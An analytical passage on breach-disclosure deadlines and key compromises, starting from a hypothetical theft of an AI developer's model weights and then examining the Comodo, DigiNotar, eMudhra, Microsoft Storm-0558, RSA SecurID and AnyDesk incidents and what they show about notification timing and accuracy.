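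A hypothetical case shows how much the wording matters. A listed AI developer keeps a model's weights and its website's private key on the same server. On day 0, an automatic alert flags a large transfer out of the server, and the analyst on duty assumes it is a backup. On day 3, a respected security firm warns the developer that a criminal is selling its files, and encloses a list of files whose names and sizes match those on the server. On day 20, investigators confirm that an intruder copied both the weights and the key. On day 30, the board decides that the theft is material.

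The table assumes that every rule applies and that the theft meets all its other conditions, including California's requirement of an injury.

| Phrase | Earliest likely start | Latest start the developer could defend | First action due |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Obtains evidence" (CA) | Day 3 | Day 20 | Revocation by day 4 or day 21 |
| "Becomes aware" (NIS2) | Day 3 | Day 4 | Early warning by day 4 or day 5 |
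| "Reasonably believes" (CIRCIA, not yet in force) | Day 3 | Day 3 | Report by day 6 |
| "Discovering" (California) | Day 3 | Day 20 | Report by day 18 or day 35 |
| "Determines to be material" (SEC) | Day 20 | Day 30 | Filing four business days later |

The alert on day 0 probably doesn't start any of these clocks, because an unexplained transfer doesn't give the developer reasonable certainty of a theft. Under the Commission's test the developer still had to assess the alert promptly, and a regulator might criticise the analyst's quick assumption. The developer has reasonable certainty once it connects the matching file list with the alert. Waiting until day 20 for the investigators would be much too late under NIS2 or CIRCIA.

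The start of the clock is easier to dispute under the certificate rule. A list of file names suggests that the criminal has the key but doesn't prove it, and the CA knows nothing until someone sends it the list. If the security firm had sent the CA a new message signed with the stolen key, the 24 hours would have started at once. The developer can avoid the dispute by asking for revocation on day 3, because a CA must revoke within 24 hours of the owner's request regardless of the evidence.

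In California the developer could argue that it only suspected the theft on day 3 and discovered it on day 20. That would delay the deadline by 17 days, which is more than the 14-day difference between a 24-hour deadline and a 15-day one. This is less of a problem in New York and Illinois, because a developer that already has the facts can't gain time by declining to draw the obvious conclusion.

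The SEC's phrase gives the company the most control over when the clock starts. The board would have trouble explaining why it needed ten days after the investigators' report to decide that losing its best model mattered to investors. But regulators would have to show that the delay was unreasonable, which is harder than showing that the company missed a fixed deadline.

### The incentive to investigate slowly

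If the clock starts only when a company is certain of a compromise, the company can delay disclosure by taking longer to become certain. It could assign one investigator instead of ten, or wait for a final report when the draft already confirms the compromise. In 2018 the SEC fined what remained of Yahoo $35 million over a breach that Yahoo's security team discovered in December 2014 but the company didn't disclose to investors until September 2016. The SEC found that senior managers and lawyers knew of the breach but failed to investigate it properly. DigiNotar likewise kept quiet about its break-in for weeks in 2011.

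An investigation can be slow for legitimate reasons. Investigators may want to watch an intruder for a few days to find every way in, because closing only one would alert the intruder, who could then hide better. A mistaken announcement can also frighten customers into replacing keys that were never at risk. Both concerns support keeping an early report confidential more than they support delaying it.

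Staged reporting deals with part of the problem. An early warning under NIS2 needs only a few facts, which the company can correct in the 72-hour report, so it can't easily claim that it needed more time to write. But the first stage still starts only when the company becomes aware of the compromise, so a company can avoid every stage by not becoming aware.

Lawmakers can also start the clock when a company should have known of a breach. American health privacy rules treat a breach as discovered on the first day that the organisation knew of it or would have known "by exercising reasonable diligence". Under that test, a regulator could argue that the developer in the example discovered the theft on day 0, because a careful analyst would have checked whether a backup was due. The drawback is that the test is easier to enforce against a company with good logs, which record what it should have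 noticed, than against a company with no logs, where a regulator has little evidence.

A "should have known" rule therefore needs a duty to monitor. The Commission's NIS2 regulation requires the businesses it covers to log relevant network traffic, among other things, and to keep the logs for a period set in advance. It doesn't specify how long, so a company can choose 90 days and be unable to investigate a year-long intrusion. For model weights, a more useful rule would require developers to record every bulk transfer out of the systems that hold them and to keep those records, which would be tiny compared with the weights, for several years.

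A fourth remedy is to start the clock at an event that the company can't postpone, as the certificate rules do when a problem report arrives. A similar rule could give AI developers, say, five days from a credible outside report to confirm the theft, rule it out or tell the authorities that they can't yet do either. Developers would receive some worthless reports, as CAs do, so the rule would have to require reports to include specific evidence, such as a sample of the weights. The rule wouldn't help with thefts that no outsider notices, which may be most thefts of weights.

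### When the law allows a delay

Some laws let the authorities postpone a disclosure, and the SEC's rule has the most detailed procedure. The US Attorney General can delay a company's filing for up to 30 days, then for up to another 30, and in extraordinary circumstances for up to 60 more if national security is at stake. Any longer delay needs an order from the SEC. In the example, the filing is due around day 35, so it could be delayed until about day 155 without an SEC order.

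The Justice Department decides whether to allow a delay based on how dangerous the disclosure itself would be. A theft of weights could gravely threaten national security and still not qualify, because announcing it might do no further harm. A delay is easier to justify if the announcement would reveal a flaw that other companies haven't fixed, or alert a thief whom the FBI is about to arrest. Companies apply through the FBI, which won't process a request unless it arrives immediately after the company decides that the incident is material.

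AT&T obtained two such delays in 2024. It learned in April that a hacker claimed to have copied call and text records, which turned out to cover nearly all its mobile customers. The Justice Department approved the delays in May and June, and AT&T told the public on 12 July, 84 days after learning of the claim.

American state laws on personal data often let the police ask a company to delay telling its customers if the notice would impede a criminal investigation. Confidential reports to authorities need such exceptions less, because they don't alert the thief. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the CSIRT that receives a report can delay passing it to other countries in exceptional cases, but the manufacturer must still file on time.

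The certificate rules have no exception for police investigations. A CA can depart from them only as far as the law requires, for example to obey a court order. Police might want a stolen key's certificate to stay valid for another week so they can trace the thief, but everyone who trusts the certificate would be exposed in the meantime without knowing it. Revoking the certificate protects them, although the thief can also read the public revocation list.

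## Certificate authority breaches: Comodo, DigiNotar and eMudhra

Two CAs issued fraudulent certificates to intruders in 2011. Comodo noticed the same day and quickly told browser makers, while DigiNotar did not tell them or the authorities for almost six weeks. In October 2026 a researcher showed that for nearly 18 months anyone could have issued certificates in the name of a third CA, eMudhra.

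As far as investigators could tell, neither intruder in 2011 copied a CA's private key. Each got the CA's systems to sign fraudulent certificates, much as the SolarWinds attackers got their malware signed. In both 2011 cases, t0 is the day the first fraudulent certificate was issued.

### Comodo: revoked in hours, announced after a week

On 15 March 2011 an intruder used the password of an Italian reseller, which checked applicants for Comodo, to order nine certificates. They covered pages run by Google, Yahoo, Skype, Microsoft and Mozilla, among others. Comodo reported that its staff noticed the intruder still using the account and revoked all nine certificates within hours. It saw one, for Yahoo's login page, live on a server in Iran, and detected no attempt to use any of them after revocation.

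Revoking the certificates was not enough to protect users. Browsers at the time checked with the CA whether a certificate was still valid, but they usually accepted it if they got no reply, and anyone who could intercept a victim's connection to Yahoo could also block that check. Comodo therefore told the browser makers, who hard-coded permanent blocks on the nine certificates into their software. Google updated Chrome on 17 March, Mozilla updated Firefox on 22 March, Microsoft updated Windows on 23 March, and Apple followed in mid-April.

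The public heard about the breach on 22 and 23 March, partly because an outsider had already found out. Jacob Appelbaum, who worked on the anonymity software Tor, noticed unexplained entries in the public source code of Chrome and Firefox and worked out that a CA had failed. He agreed to wait until Mozilla's update was ready. Mozilla had feared that a forewarned attacker would stop victims from downloading the update. Days later, it wrote that it had been wrong not to tell users sooner.

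Mozilla's later doubts about staying silent are persuasive. The intruder already had whatever certificates he had downloaded, and an announcement would not have given them to anyone else. It could have led worried users to switch on the Firefox setting that rejects a certificate when the CA doesn't answer a revocation check. But nobody has identified a person harmed by that week's delay, so it probably did little harm.

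### DigiNotar: six weeks of silence

DigiNotar was a small Dutch CA that also issued certificates for government services. The Dutch security firm Fox-IT investigated the break-in and published an interim report in September 2011 and a final one in August 2012. The dates up to 4 August come from its investigation.

| Date in 2011 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 June | The intruder controls DigiNotar's public-facing web servers |
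| 10 July | First fraudulent certificates, including one for all of Google's google.com sites |
| 19 July | A routine check reveals the break-in to DigiNotar |
| 20 July | The intruder creates the last known fraudulent certificate |
| 27 July | First sign of anyone using the Google certificate |
| 28 July | First sign of its use in Iran |
| 4 August | Use in Iran surges |
| 28 August | A Gmail user in Iran asks about a browser warning |
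| 29 August | The German government's response team alerts its Dutch counterpart, and DigiNotar revokes the Google certificate |

Fox-IT counted 531 fraudulent certificates, for sites that included Facebook, Skype and the CIA. DigiNotar found and revoked many of them in July and believed that it had finished, but it had missed the Google certificate. It could not compile a reliable list of the fraudulent certificates because the intruder had tampered with its logs. Its status server compounded the problem by returning "good" for any certificate that DigiNotar had not revoked, even one it had no record of issuing. The CA/Browser Forum later banned such responses.

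Whenever a browser checked the Google certificate, that server also logged the IP address the request came from. Fox-IT's interim report gave a figure of around 300,000 addresses, more than 99% of them in Iran, and the final report gave 298,140, about 95% of them in Iran. The number of victims may differ, because a family can share one address, one person can use several in a month, and a browser that never sent a request was not logged.

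DigiNotar discovered the break-in on 19 July, eight days before the first known use of the Google certificate and 16 days before the surge. If it had told the browser makers at once, and they had stopped trusting all its certificates within a week, the block would have prevented all the interception in Fox-IT's figures for browsers that received it. Blocking only the certificates on DigiNotar's list would have left the Google certificate working, because it was not on the list.

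Finding and revoking that one certificate might have been enough. Whoever intercepted the traffic let the browsers' revocation checks through to DigiNotar, which is why the log exists. If DigiNotar had revoked the certificate, its server would have returned "revoked" and most of those browsers would have refused to connect, at least until the interceptors started blocking the checks.

A few months earlier, Google had built into Chrome a list of the CAs allowed to vouch for Google's own sites. DigiNotar was not on it, so the Gmail user saw a warning and asked about it on Google's help forum, which led to the break-in becoming public. Victims with other browsers saw nothing unusual.

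Browser makers began to block DigiNotar within two days of the exposure. Mozilla at first exempted certificates for Dutch government services, because the Dutch authorities believed the intruder had not reached that part of the company. Fox-IT's investigation undermined this belief, and in the early hours of 3 September the government withdrew its trust and took over running DigiNotar's systems. Microsoft delayed its Windows update in the Netherlands for about a week so that officials could replace certificates. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 22 days after the exposure.

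### What Dutch and EU law changed

When DigiNotar found the break-in, the EU's 1999 directive on electronic signatures did not require CAs to report security breaches. EU telecoms law imposed such a duty on network operators, but not on CAs.

The EU closed the gap with eIDAS, a regulation on electronic identification and trust services adopted in 2014. From July 2016, Article 19 required CAs to notify their national supervisor within 24 hours of learning of a breach with a significant impact. CAs also had to tell customers without undue delay if the breach was likely to harm them, and the supervisor could inform the public or order the CA to do so. NIS2 took over this duty in October 2024 and kept the 24-hour deadline.

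Had Article 19 applied to DigiNotar, it would have required the company to report the breach to a Dutch regulator by 20 July, a week before the first known use of the Google certificate. Browser makers are not among the recipients the article lists, so the regulator would have had to recognise the danger and alert Mozilla and Google.

Dutch law changed more slowly. In October 2011 the Dutch parliament asked for a general duty to report serious breaches, and the government cited DigiNotar when it proposed one. The duty took effect in January 2018, more than six years after the break-in. It required providers of vital services to report to the National Cyber Security Centre, and it became part of a broader network security law that November.

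A 2024 amendment to eIDAS could make it harder for browser makers to respond to a breach. It requires them to recognise "qualified" website certificates, which EU governments supervise. They may still block one as a precaution if they have substantiated concerns about a breach, but they must explain those concerns in writing to the Commission and the supervisor, which can tell them to stop. They could easily substantiate concerns about an obviously broken key. The rule could cause more trouble in a case like DigiNotar's, where browser makers distrusted everything because nobody knew how far the intruder had got.

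### eMudhra: private keys smaller than 256

eMudhra's problem began on 30 April 2025 with a key ceremony, the formal procedure in which a CA creates its keys. Staff generated 16 sound intermediate keys in secure hardware. The company wanted to move them to sites in the US and the EU that used another make of hardware, so its engineers wrote a script to export each key in encrypted form and load it again. Mahadik (2026), in *eMudhra security incident*, reports that the April run was a rehearsal for the real move in July. For eight keys, one line of the script kept the first byte of the private key and threw away the rest.

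These are elliptic-curve keys, in which the private key is a whole number d and the public key Q is a point on a curve:

Q = d × G

G is a fixed, public point. A proper 384-bit private key d has about 10^115 possible values, far too many to try. A single-byte key has only 255 usable values, so an attacker can compute 1 × G, 2 × G and so on until the result matches the public key in the certificate. One of the eight private keys was 4. Scott Helme, a security researcher, recovered all eight on his laptop in less than a second, according to Help Net Security's *eMudhra security blunder left trusted CA signing keys exposed to anyone* (2026).

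The damaged copies were stored beside the originals under almost identical labels, and staff sent the wrong ones for certification. Six of the resulting intermediates could issue website certificates and two could issue software-signing certificates. They passed two audit cycles because a weak key still produces valid signatures. eMudhra pointed out that the CA/Browser Forum's rules did not require it to test the strength of its own keys, although they do require CAs to reject known weak keys from customers.

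A second CA, Sectigo (formerly Comodo), also missed the weakness. In May 2025 it cross-signed all eight, issuing its own certificates for the same public keys so that software that trusted Sectigo's root would accept them too.

A few weeks later, on 3 June, Sectigo told eMudhra that the signatures on revocation lists from six of eMudhra's intermediates did not verify, according to the case's entry on Mozilla's bug tracker (Mozilla Bugzilla, 2025). eMudhra's mail system quarantined the message by mistake. In a companion entry, eMudhra explained that it had signed the lists with an incorrect key configuration. A mix-up between sound and damaged copies could produce this fault. The entry for the weak keys (Mozilla Bugzilla, *eMudhra*, 2026) links to the 2025 one, but that doesn't prove the six intermediates were among the eight. If they were, eMudhra had a clue more than 16 months before anyone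 understood it.

### The staged embargo

A researcher known as Wayne found the keys on Saturday 17 October 2026 while checking the root programmes' shared register of CAs. He signed the message "We have a problem here – Wayne" with each key and sent the results to Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and eMudhra. eMudhra (2026) reproduces Mozilla's times for the first evening, and most of the later dates come from the disclosure page, *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026).

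| Date | Who learned or acted |
|---|---|
| 17 October, 20:06 UTC | Mozilla receives the report |
| 17 October, 22:59 UTC | Mozilla's block has reached Firefox users with standard settings; Chrome blocks the certificates the same day |
| 18 October | eMudhra revokes all eight |
| 19 October | Apple blocks them; other organisations that maintain lists of trusted CAs hear of the problem |
| 20 October | Microsoft blocks them; Mozilla and others tell the public |

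Android phones received a block on 19 October through Google Play Services, according to The Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm eMudhra?*

The order of notification followed how fast each group could protect people. Mozilla and Google heard first because they can send a block to browsers in the background. The maintainers of Linux distributions and programming languages, who have to prepare and publish new software, heard on the Monday. Root.cz's *Certifikační autoritě eMudhra unikly klíče, prohlížeče urychleně revokují* puts the public announcement at 15:00 in central Europe on the Tuesday, a little under three days after Wayne's report.

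The case for silence was much stronger than it had been with Comodo. The eight certificates were already public, so anyone who learned of the flaw could calculate their private keys and start forging. An announcement on Saturday night would have let criminals do this while Safari, Edge and Android still accepted the forgeries.

The embargo was never secure, though, because Firefox's block list and certificate revocations are public. Someone who noticed on Sunday that eight intermediates from the same ceremony had suddenly been blocked or revoked could have examined their public keys and found the flaw, just as Appelbaum had worked backwards from the block lists in 2011. Any organisation told on Monday could also have leaked it. Three days was probably close to the longest that a flaw this easy to rediscover could be kept secret.

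Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, learned of the problem at about 17:00 UTC on Monday and worked on its most critical services first. iTnews' *Cloudflare warns fixing botched eMudhra certs goes beyond browsers* reports that Cloudflare finished its main repairs at 19:20 UTC on Tuesday, about six hours after the announcement. A company with Cloudflare's resources needed more than a day, so most of the others told on Monday cannot have finished before the announcement. Telling them on Saturday would have given them two more days, but more people would have had to keep the secret over a weekend.

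Under India's six-hour rule, CERT-In should also have been among the first to know. It issued a public advisory (Mint, 2026) on 21 October, after the main browsers had blocked the certificates.

### Software that stayed exposed

The blocks protected browsers but missed much of the other software that relies on certificates. The command-line program curl on a Mac reads its own file of trusted roots and never checks for revocation, so it kept accepting the compromised chain after Apple's block. Apple later fixed this with macOS updates. According to Mediasat, Edge on Windows 10 still connected to test sites that used the compromised certificates when Ars Technica first reported the story. Programs written in the language Go needed rebuilding with a corrected version. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains Go's cryptography, expected a long clean-up of smart devices, software containers and forgotten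 Linux machines.

Cross-signing made the repair harder. Deleting eMudhra's root from a list of trusted CAs cut only one of the two paths to the weak keys, because the other ran through an old Sectigo root. Sectigo revoked its cross-signed certificates, but that has no effect on software that doesn't check for revocation. The suggested workaround for curl was to delete both roots, but deleting Sectigo's can break connections to legitimate sites.

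Nobody knows whether anyone used the keys before October 2026. The transparency logs contain no certificates from these intermediates. According to the disclosure page, this means nobody could have attacked users of Chrome, Firefox, Edge or Safari, because those browsers reject unlogged certificates. This reasoning holds for websites viewed in those browsers, but not for curl, smart doorbells, or software signed under the other two intermediates, which the logs don't cover.

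Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) examined evidence of attempted exploitation after the disclosure and how much of the internet remained unpatched. AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026) summarises the findings. These attempts to open a connection took place over one week, and in about 160 of them the certificate did not match the site the visitor had requested. Some may have come from administrators testing their own systems, so the total is a poor measure of the number of attackers.

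### An assurance that didn't last

eMudhra revoked the eight certificates faster than the rules required, since a CA has seven days for an intermediate. It described the interval as 14 hours from "confirming the issue", while its chairman counted the same 14 hours from discovery. By either count Firefox and Chrome had blocked the certificates long before, and the revocation mattered mainly to other software.

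The company was less reliable about the extent of the problem. On 19 October an eMudhra engineer wrote on Bugzilla that the other eight keys from the ceremony, all RSA, had taken a different path through the code and were safe. The company revoked those too on 7 November. On 10 November it explained in its full report that the RSA keys had gone through the same faulty step. The script had not shortened them, but their secret parts had been in the ceremony computer's ordinary memory, outside the secure hardware, and eMudhra could not show that it had handled them according to its own rules.

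eMudhra had repeatedly stressed that the eight weak intermediates never issued a certificate to anyone. But according to Mahadik, the November report listed 195 customer certificates from the second group, 130 of them from one of the RSA intermediates, for universities, a county and other organisations.

DigiNotar's government certificates had also been described as safe at first and then withdrawn, in 2011. An early report has to describe the extent of a compromise before the investigation is finished, and the CA has good reason to hope that the damage is small. Recipients should therefore treat "these keys are unaffected" as provisional, and a rule could require the CA to say what evidence supports it. eMudhra would have needed logs showing where each RSA key had been, and it turned out not to have them.

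The root programmes acted against more than the eight intermediates. Mozilla and Google removed the root that had signed them, which forced about 30,800 certificates in one American customer network onto another chain. On 22 October eMudhra's board decided to leave the website certificate business. Chrome and Firefox set 16 November as the last date for new certificates from its older root. iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports that Microsoft would start removing all ten of the company's remaining roots the same day, and Apple would end trust in older certificates as well on 30 November. The accounting firm KPMG was due to finish an independent review by 4 December.

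eMudhra complained of disproportionate scrutiny. Its shares lost 40% in two days over a business that brought in about 1% of revenue, according to Hindustan Times' *eMudhra shuts global website certificate business after key flaws exposed*. A CA that finds a similar mistake by itself may conclude that owning up would be ruinous. What should deter it from hiding the mistake is that outsiders can check public keys for themselves, and DigiNotar's bankruptcy is a warning about what happens to a CA they catch.

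### How much was due to delay

| | Comodo | DigiNotar | eMudhra |
|---|---|---|---|
| t0, others can obtain or issue false certificates | 15 March 2011 | 10 July 2011 | 30 April 2025 at the earliest |
| t1, the CA knows | 15 March | 19 July | 17 October 2026 |
| t2, browser makers or authorities know | By 16 March | 29 August | 17 October |
| t3, the public knows | 22–23 March | 28–29 August | 20 October |
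| t4, the first browsers block the certificates | 17 March | 29–30 August | 17 October |
| Known interception | None confirmed | About 300,000 addresses | None confirmed |

The length of exposure evidently doesn't predict the harm. eMudhra had the longest exposure, with 535 days between the ceremony and the first blocks, compared with about 50 at DigiNotar, but only DigiNotar's breach has a large number of known victims. One reason is that someone wanted to read Iranians' email in 2011 and could divert their traffic. No comparable attacker is known to have found eMudhra's keys. If one had found them in 2025, the quick response in October 2026 would have come far too late for the people it targeted.

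The number of fraudulent certificates is also a poor guide. DigiNotar's intruder created 531, but one accounted for all the interception that Fox-IT measured. An attacker with eMudhra's keys could have created any number of them.

The interception that followed 19 July can be attributed to DigiNotar's silence, because the company knew of the break-in before the misuse began and the browser makers had the means to stop it. This reasoning changes only the date of the notice and holds the attacker and the technology constant, so it supports a stronger claim than a comparison between the cases could. The same reasoning suggests that, in Comodo's case, the week before public disclosure caused almost no harm. With eMudhra, the three-day embargo made up about half of one per cent of the exposure. Testing the keys at the ceremony would have prevented all of the exposure, and eMudhra admits that such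 a test would have caught the fault.

Defences have also improved since 2011, partly because of DigiNotar. Google engineers proposed Certificate Transparency a few months after the break-in, and Chrome has required it for all new website certificates since 2018. If that rule had existed in 2011, the intruder would have had to log the Google certificate for Chrome to accept it. Google could then have spotted the certificate about 16 days before its first known use, even if DigiNotar had disclosed nothing.

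## Stolen vendor signing keys: Microsoft in 2023 and other cases

Browser makers can block a failed certificate authority without its cooperation, but no outsider can disable the keys a company uses to sign logins for its own services. In 2023, only Microsoft could disable its stolen key or identify most of the victims. Customers also had to rely on Microsoft's explanation of the theft, which for six months included a finding the company had no evidence for.

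### An old key that opened too much

The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). Microsoft cooperated with the Board, a panel of US officials and industry experts that investigated major cyber incidents. The Board links the intruder, a group Microsoft calls Storm-0558, to the Chinese government.

Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign login tokens for consumer email accounts. It meant to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed this, and that year it stopped replacing consumer keys because a manual replacement had caused a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys, so the 2016 key still worked in 2023.

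A consumer key should not have given access to the mailboxes of companies and governments. In 2018 Microsoft began publishing its consumer and business keys in one place. According to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the email system switched to this shared source in 2022, and its developers assumed that a software library would check which kind of account each key was for. The library checked only that the signature was valid, so the thief could forge a token for almost any account on Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service.

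The thief got into the email of 22 organisations and into 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. The victims included the US commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and Congressman Don Bacon. The thief downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 May 2023 | First known access to a victim's email |
| 15–16 June | The State Department notices and tells Microsoft |
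| 19 June | Microsoft starts to notify organisations |
| 24 June | Microsoft disables the stolen key |
| 26 June | Microsoft establishes that the thief is forging tokens with its key |
| 4 July | Microsoft starts to notify individuals |
| 11 July | Microsoft tells the public |
| 6 September | Microsoft publishes its explanation of the theft |
| November | Microsoft tells the Board that the explanation was inaccurate |
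| 12 March 2024 | Microsoft corrects it in public |

The Board reports that Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June and learned on 26 June that the thief was using it. These dates are hard to reconcile, since Microsoft is unlikely to have disabled the key before it knew about the thief's use of it, and the Board does not explain the order.

Nobody knows when the key was stolen (t0). Microsoft suspects it was taken between April and August 2021, when the same group used an engineer's account to enter the company's corporate network, but has no direct evidence of a connection. If so, the group had the key for roughly two years. The date of first misuse is also uncertain, because Microsoft normally kept the relevant logs for 30 days. The first known misuse, on 15 May, was 32 days before the State Department's warning, so earlier break-ins may have left no record.

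### What the customer's logs made possible

The State Department found the intrusion because it had paid for Microsoft's most expensive government licence, which included a log of every access to a mailbox. Its security team had spent three years learning which applications normally opened its mail and had written a rule, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", to flag anything else. Microsoft's servers accepted the forged tokens as genuine, but the pattern of access was unusual. The team investigated the alert even though the rule had raised false alarms before.

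CISA later imitated the attack and concluded that the thief could not have avoided creating entries in that log. Any victim with the log could therefore have detected the theft in principle, but few if any of the other victims had bought the log. Risky Business' *CSRB Lashes Microsoft's Cascade of Security Failures* makes the same point about organisations that did not pay. The log alone would not have been enough, though. The Board heard that few organisations analysed it in detail and that smaller ones would struggle to do so.

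The missing logs also made the warnings less useful. Microsoft told the Commerce Department on 23 June that the thief had taken the department's data on 21 June, but records it supplied later showed access from 6 June. Commerce could not check this for itself. Microsoft switched on the better logging after the attack, but this recorded only new activity. Microsoft had never collected the older data for customers without the licence.

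Victims learn from a notice that someone read their mail, but without logs they can't work out which messages were read, which is what a diplomat preparing for a trip to Beijing most needs to know. The Board recommended that cloud companies provide such logs free of charge and keep them for at least six months.

### Eight days on the wrong theory

Microsoft learned of the intrusion from its customer on 16 June and disabled the key eight days later. For most of that time it assumed that the thief had stolen passwords or taken valid tokens from victims' devices. This mistake gave the thief more time, and the State Department found that six more of its accounts had been entered between 21 and 24 June. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre followed Microsoft's early advice and spent the first two days of its investigation collecting as many of the victims' devices as it could, particularly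 iPhones, although nothing on them could have explained the attack.

A 72-hour deadline counted from the State Department's warning would have fallen on 19 June, a week before Microsoft understood what had happened. Microsoft would have wrongly attributed the breach to the victims' devices. Such a report would still have been better than none, because the authorities would have learned which accounts to look at, but the error shows why a first notice should separate what the company has confirmed from what it assumes. The Board similarly recommended that cloud companies state both what they know and what they don't.

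Better design could have shortened the delay. Google checks login tokens against its record of issued tokens where possible, whereas Microsoft's system accepted tokens it had never issued.

Victims could do little to stop the thief once they were told. They could suspend a mailbox, look for related activity and warn the people named in the stolen emails, but changing a password would not block forged tokens. Microsoft emailed Bacon to suggest that he change his password. He thought the email looked fraudulent and changed the password without using the link. He learned that someone had read his mail only when the FBI contacted him a month later. Other victims dismissed Microsoft's messages as spam, so the FBI decided to notify every account owner it could identify.

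Microsoft disabled the key on 24 June, 17 days before the public announcement on 11 July. In its July notice, Microsoft (2023) wrote that there was "no immediate risk to customers" because the key had been disabled. An earlier announcement could have helped victims who had missed their private notices. It could have ended the thief's access sooner only if it came before 24 June, when it might also have warned the thief.

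Microsoft had no general legal duty in the United States to report the stolen key. Congress had passed CIRCIA, but no reporting rule under it was in force, and the SEC's Item 1.05 first applied in December 2023. EU data protection law probably required notice if the thief had read the email of people there, but that duty arose from access to the emails, regardless of how the thief got in. The Board asked cloud companies to report suspected attacks by foreign states "even in the absence of a regulatory obligation" and asked federal agencies to consider requiring this in their contracts.

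### Six months without a correction

On 6 September 2023 Microsoft announced that it had concluded its investigation. It said that a signing system had crashed in April 2021 and saved a copy of its memory, called a crash dump. A software fault had left the key in the dump, staff had moved the dump to the corporate network, and the intruder had access to it through the engineer's account. Microsoft called this sequence "the most probable mechanism" but admitted that it had no logs of the theft.

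That caution covered only the last step. Microsoft presented the rest as findings, although it had never found a crash dump containing the key and had only concluded that one could have existed. The trade press repeated the account as fact. TechTarget's *How Storm 0558 hackers stole an MSA key from Microsoft* described the key as "accidentally lurking" in the engineers' system. TechTarget later added a note about the correction.

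Microsoft realised soon after publishing its account that it was inaccurate. It told the Board in November 2023 but had not decided whether to tell anyone else. When the Board asked again, Microsoft replied that explaining how it was considering an update would reveal legally privileged advice. It published a correction on 12 March 2024, 188 days after the original post and just before the Board finished its review.

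Microsoft maintained that the errors were "not material". The number of victims had not changed, its March addendum contained no new actions for customers, and its leading hypothesis was still an operational error followed by a compromise of the engineer's account. Customers could not, in fact, have blocked any particular route into Microsoft's network.

The Board had the better argument. Unless a company knows how a thief took a key, it can't be sure that it has closed the route or that the thief took no other keys. In September Microsoft had listed three faults along the supposed route and marked each as corrected, which gave customers good reason to think the problem was solved. A government deciding whether to keep sensitive email with Microsoft would have wanted to know that nobody had established how the theft happened.

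Inaccurate notice does a different kind of damage from late notice, because a reassuring explanation gives people a reason to stop looking, while those who have heard nothing may still be alert to other warnings. Outsiders did keep looking at one part of Microsoft's account, which was how widely the stolen key could be used. In July 2023, the security company Wiz concluded that the key could have signed tokens for many kinds of application besides Exchange Online. Microsoft said it had found misuse in its logs only for Exchange Online. Both can be true, since Wiz was describing what the thief could have done.

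The Board recommended that cloud companies promptly correct significant errors in their public statements, but this recommendation is not binding. Microsoft corrected its own statement after repeated questions from the Board. The Department of Homeland Security dismissed the Board's members in January 2025.

### RSA: an early warning with the main fact missing

Google's analysts have linked at least one member of Storm-0558 to the group behind an earlier theft, from the security company RSA in 2011. RSA made SecurID tokens, small devices (unrelated to the login tokens above) that display a new six-digit code every minute or so. Each device contains a secret number, called a seed, and the login server has a copy. Both calculate the code from the seed and the time:

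code = F(seed, time)

A thief with the seed can calculate the same codes as the device. To log in, the thief also needs to know whose device it is and, usually, that person's PIN. A thief can copy and use a seed in much the same way as a signing key, although the two are different.

RSA's security systems detected the attack while it was in progress. On 17 March 2011, RSA said in an open letter that the intruder had taken "certain information" related to SecurID. RSA was confident that this information did not enable a "successful direct attack" on customers, but said it could be used in a broader attack to make the tokens less effective. RSA wrote only that it had discovered the attack "recently", so the delay between discovery and disclosure can't be calculated. The warning came more than two months before any known misuse.

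RSA refused to say exactly what was stolen, as eWeek reported that June in *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*. Customers had to guess whether the thief had their seeds. Thirteen years later, the Board wrote that the group had stolen the secret keys that generate the codes. Disclosing this in 2011 would have been little help to attackers, because the thief already knew what he had and nobody else could calculate the codes without the seeds.

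In late May someone attacked the defence contractor Lockheed Martin, which said it had stopped the intruders. RSA confirmed on 2 June that the attackers had used its stolen data, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). On 6 June, 81 days after the first letter, RSA offered replacement tokens. The offer letter limited them to certain kinds of customer, though RSA's chairman told the Wall Street Journal that the company was ready to replace tokens for "virtually every customer we have", as *RSA Security offers to replace SecurID tokens* (2011) reports.

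Until then, customers could follow RSA's advice on strengthening their systems, but they couldn't change the seed inside a device, so the only full remedy was a new one. Dark Reading's *RSA Breach Leaves Customers Bracing for Worst* put the number shipped at about 25 million, too many for RSA to replace in a few weeks. But RSA could have started with the customers in most danger, and it had a good idea who they were. According to Threatpost's *RSA Says Lockheed Attack Not New Threat SecurID Will Replace Users Tokens* (2011), it had surmised in March that the thief was after defence contractors.

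No American law at the time specifically required a company to disclose stolen seeds. State data breach laws protected personal information, and RSA believed it had lost none. Its parent company, EMC, reported the attack to the SEC but, according to Sophos, expected no material effect on its finances. RSA therefore disclosed the attack sooner than any law required. The March letter would have satisfied a rule that imposed only a deadline. To help customers, the rule would also have had to require RSA to say what kind of data was missing and whether replacing their tokens would make them safe.

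### AnyDesk and NVIDIA: when to revoke a software certificate

AnyDesk, a German company that makes remote-access software, noticed signs of a break-in in mid-January 2024 and later found that the intrusion had begun in December 2023. The company did not say in its statements whether the intruder had copied the key used to sign AnyDesk's software.

Outsiders saw signs of a problem before AnyDesk announced it. In the changelog for a new version of its program, AnyDesk said it had replaced its signing certificate and would soon invalidate the old one. In *AnyDesk*, a post to a mailing list at a German university, Kohler passed this on as a possible sign of an incident. On 29 January, Germany's cybersecurity agency warned its French counterpart that the intruder might have taken private keys, according to a French notice described in BornCity's *AnyDesk hack* (2024), a post on a German technology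 blog. AnyDesk made its public statement on the evening of Friday 2 February.

In that statement, AnyDesk (2024) said it would revoke the old certificate "shortly". It planned to release new versions for every operating system first, because revocation could stop existing copies from running. Companies with customised versions were most at risk, because replacements for those were not ready.

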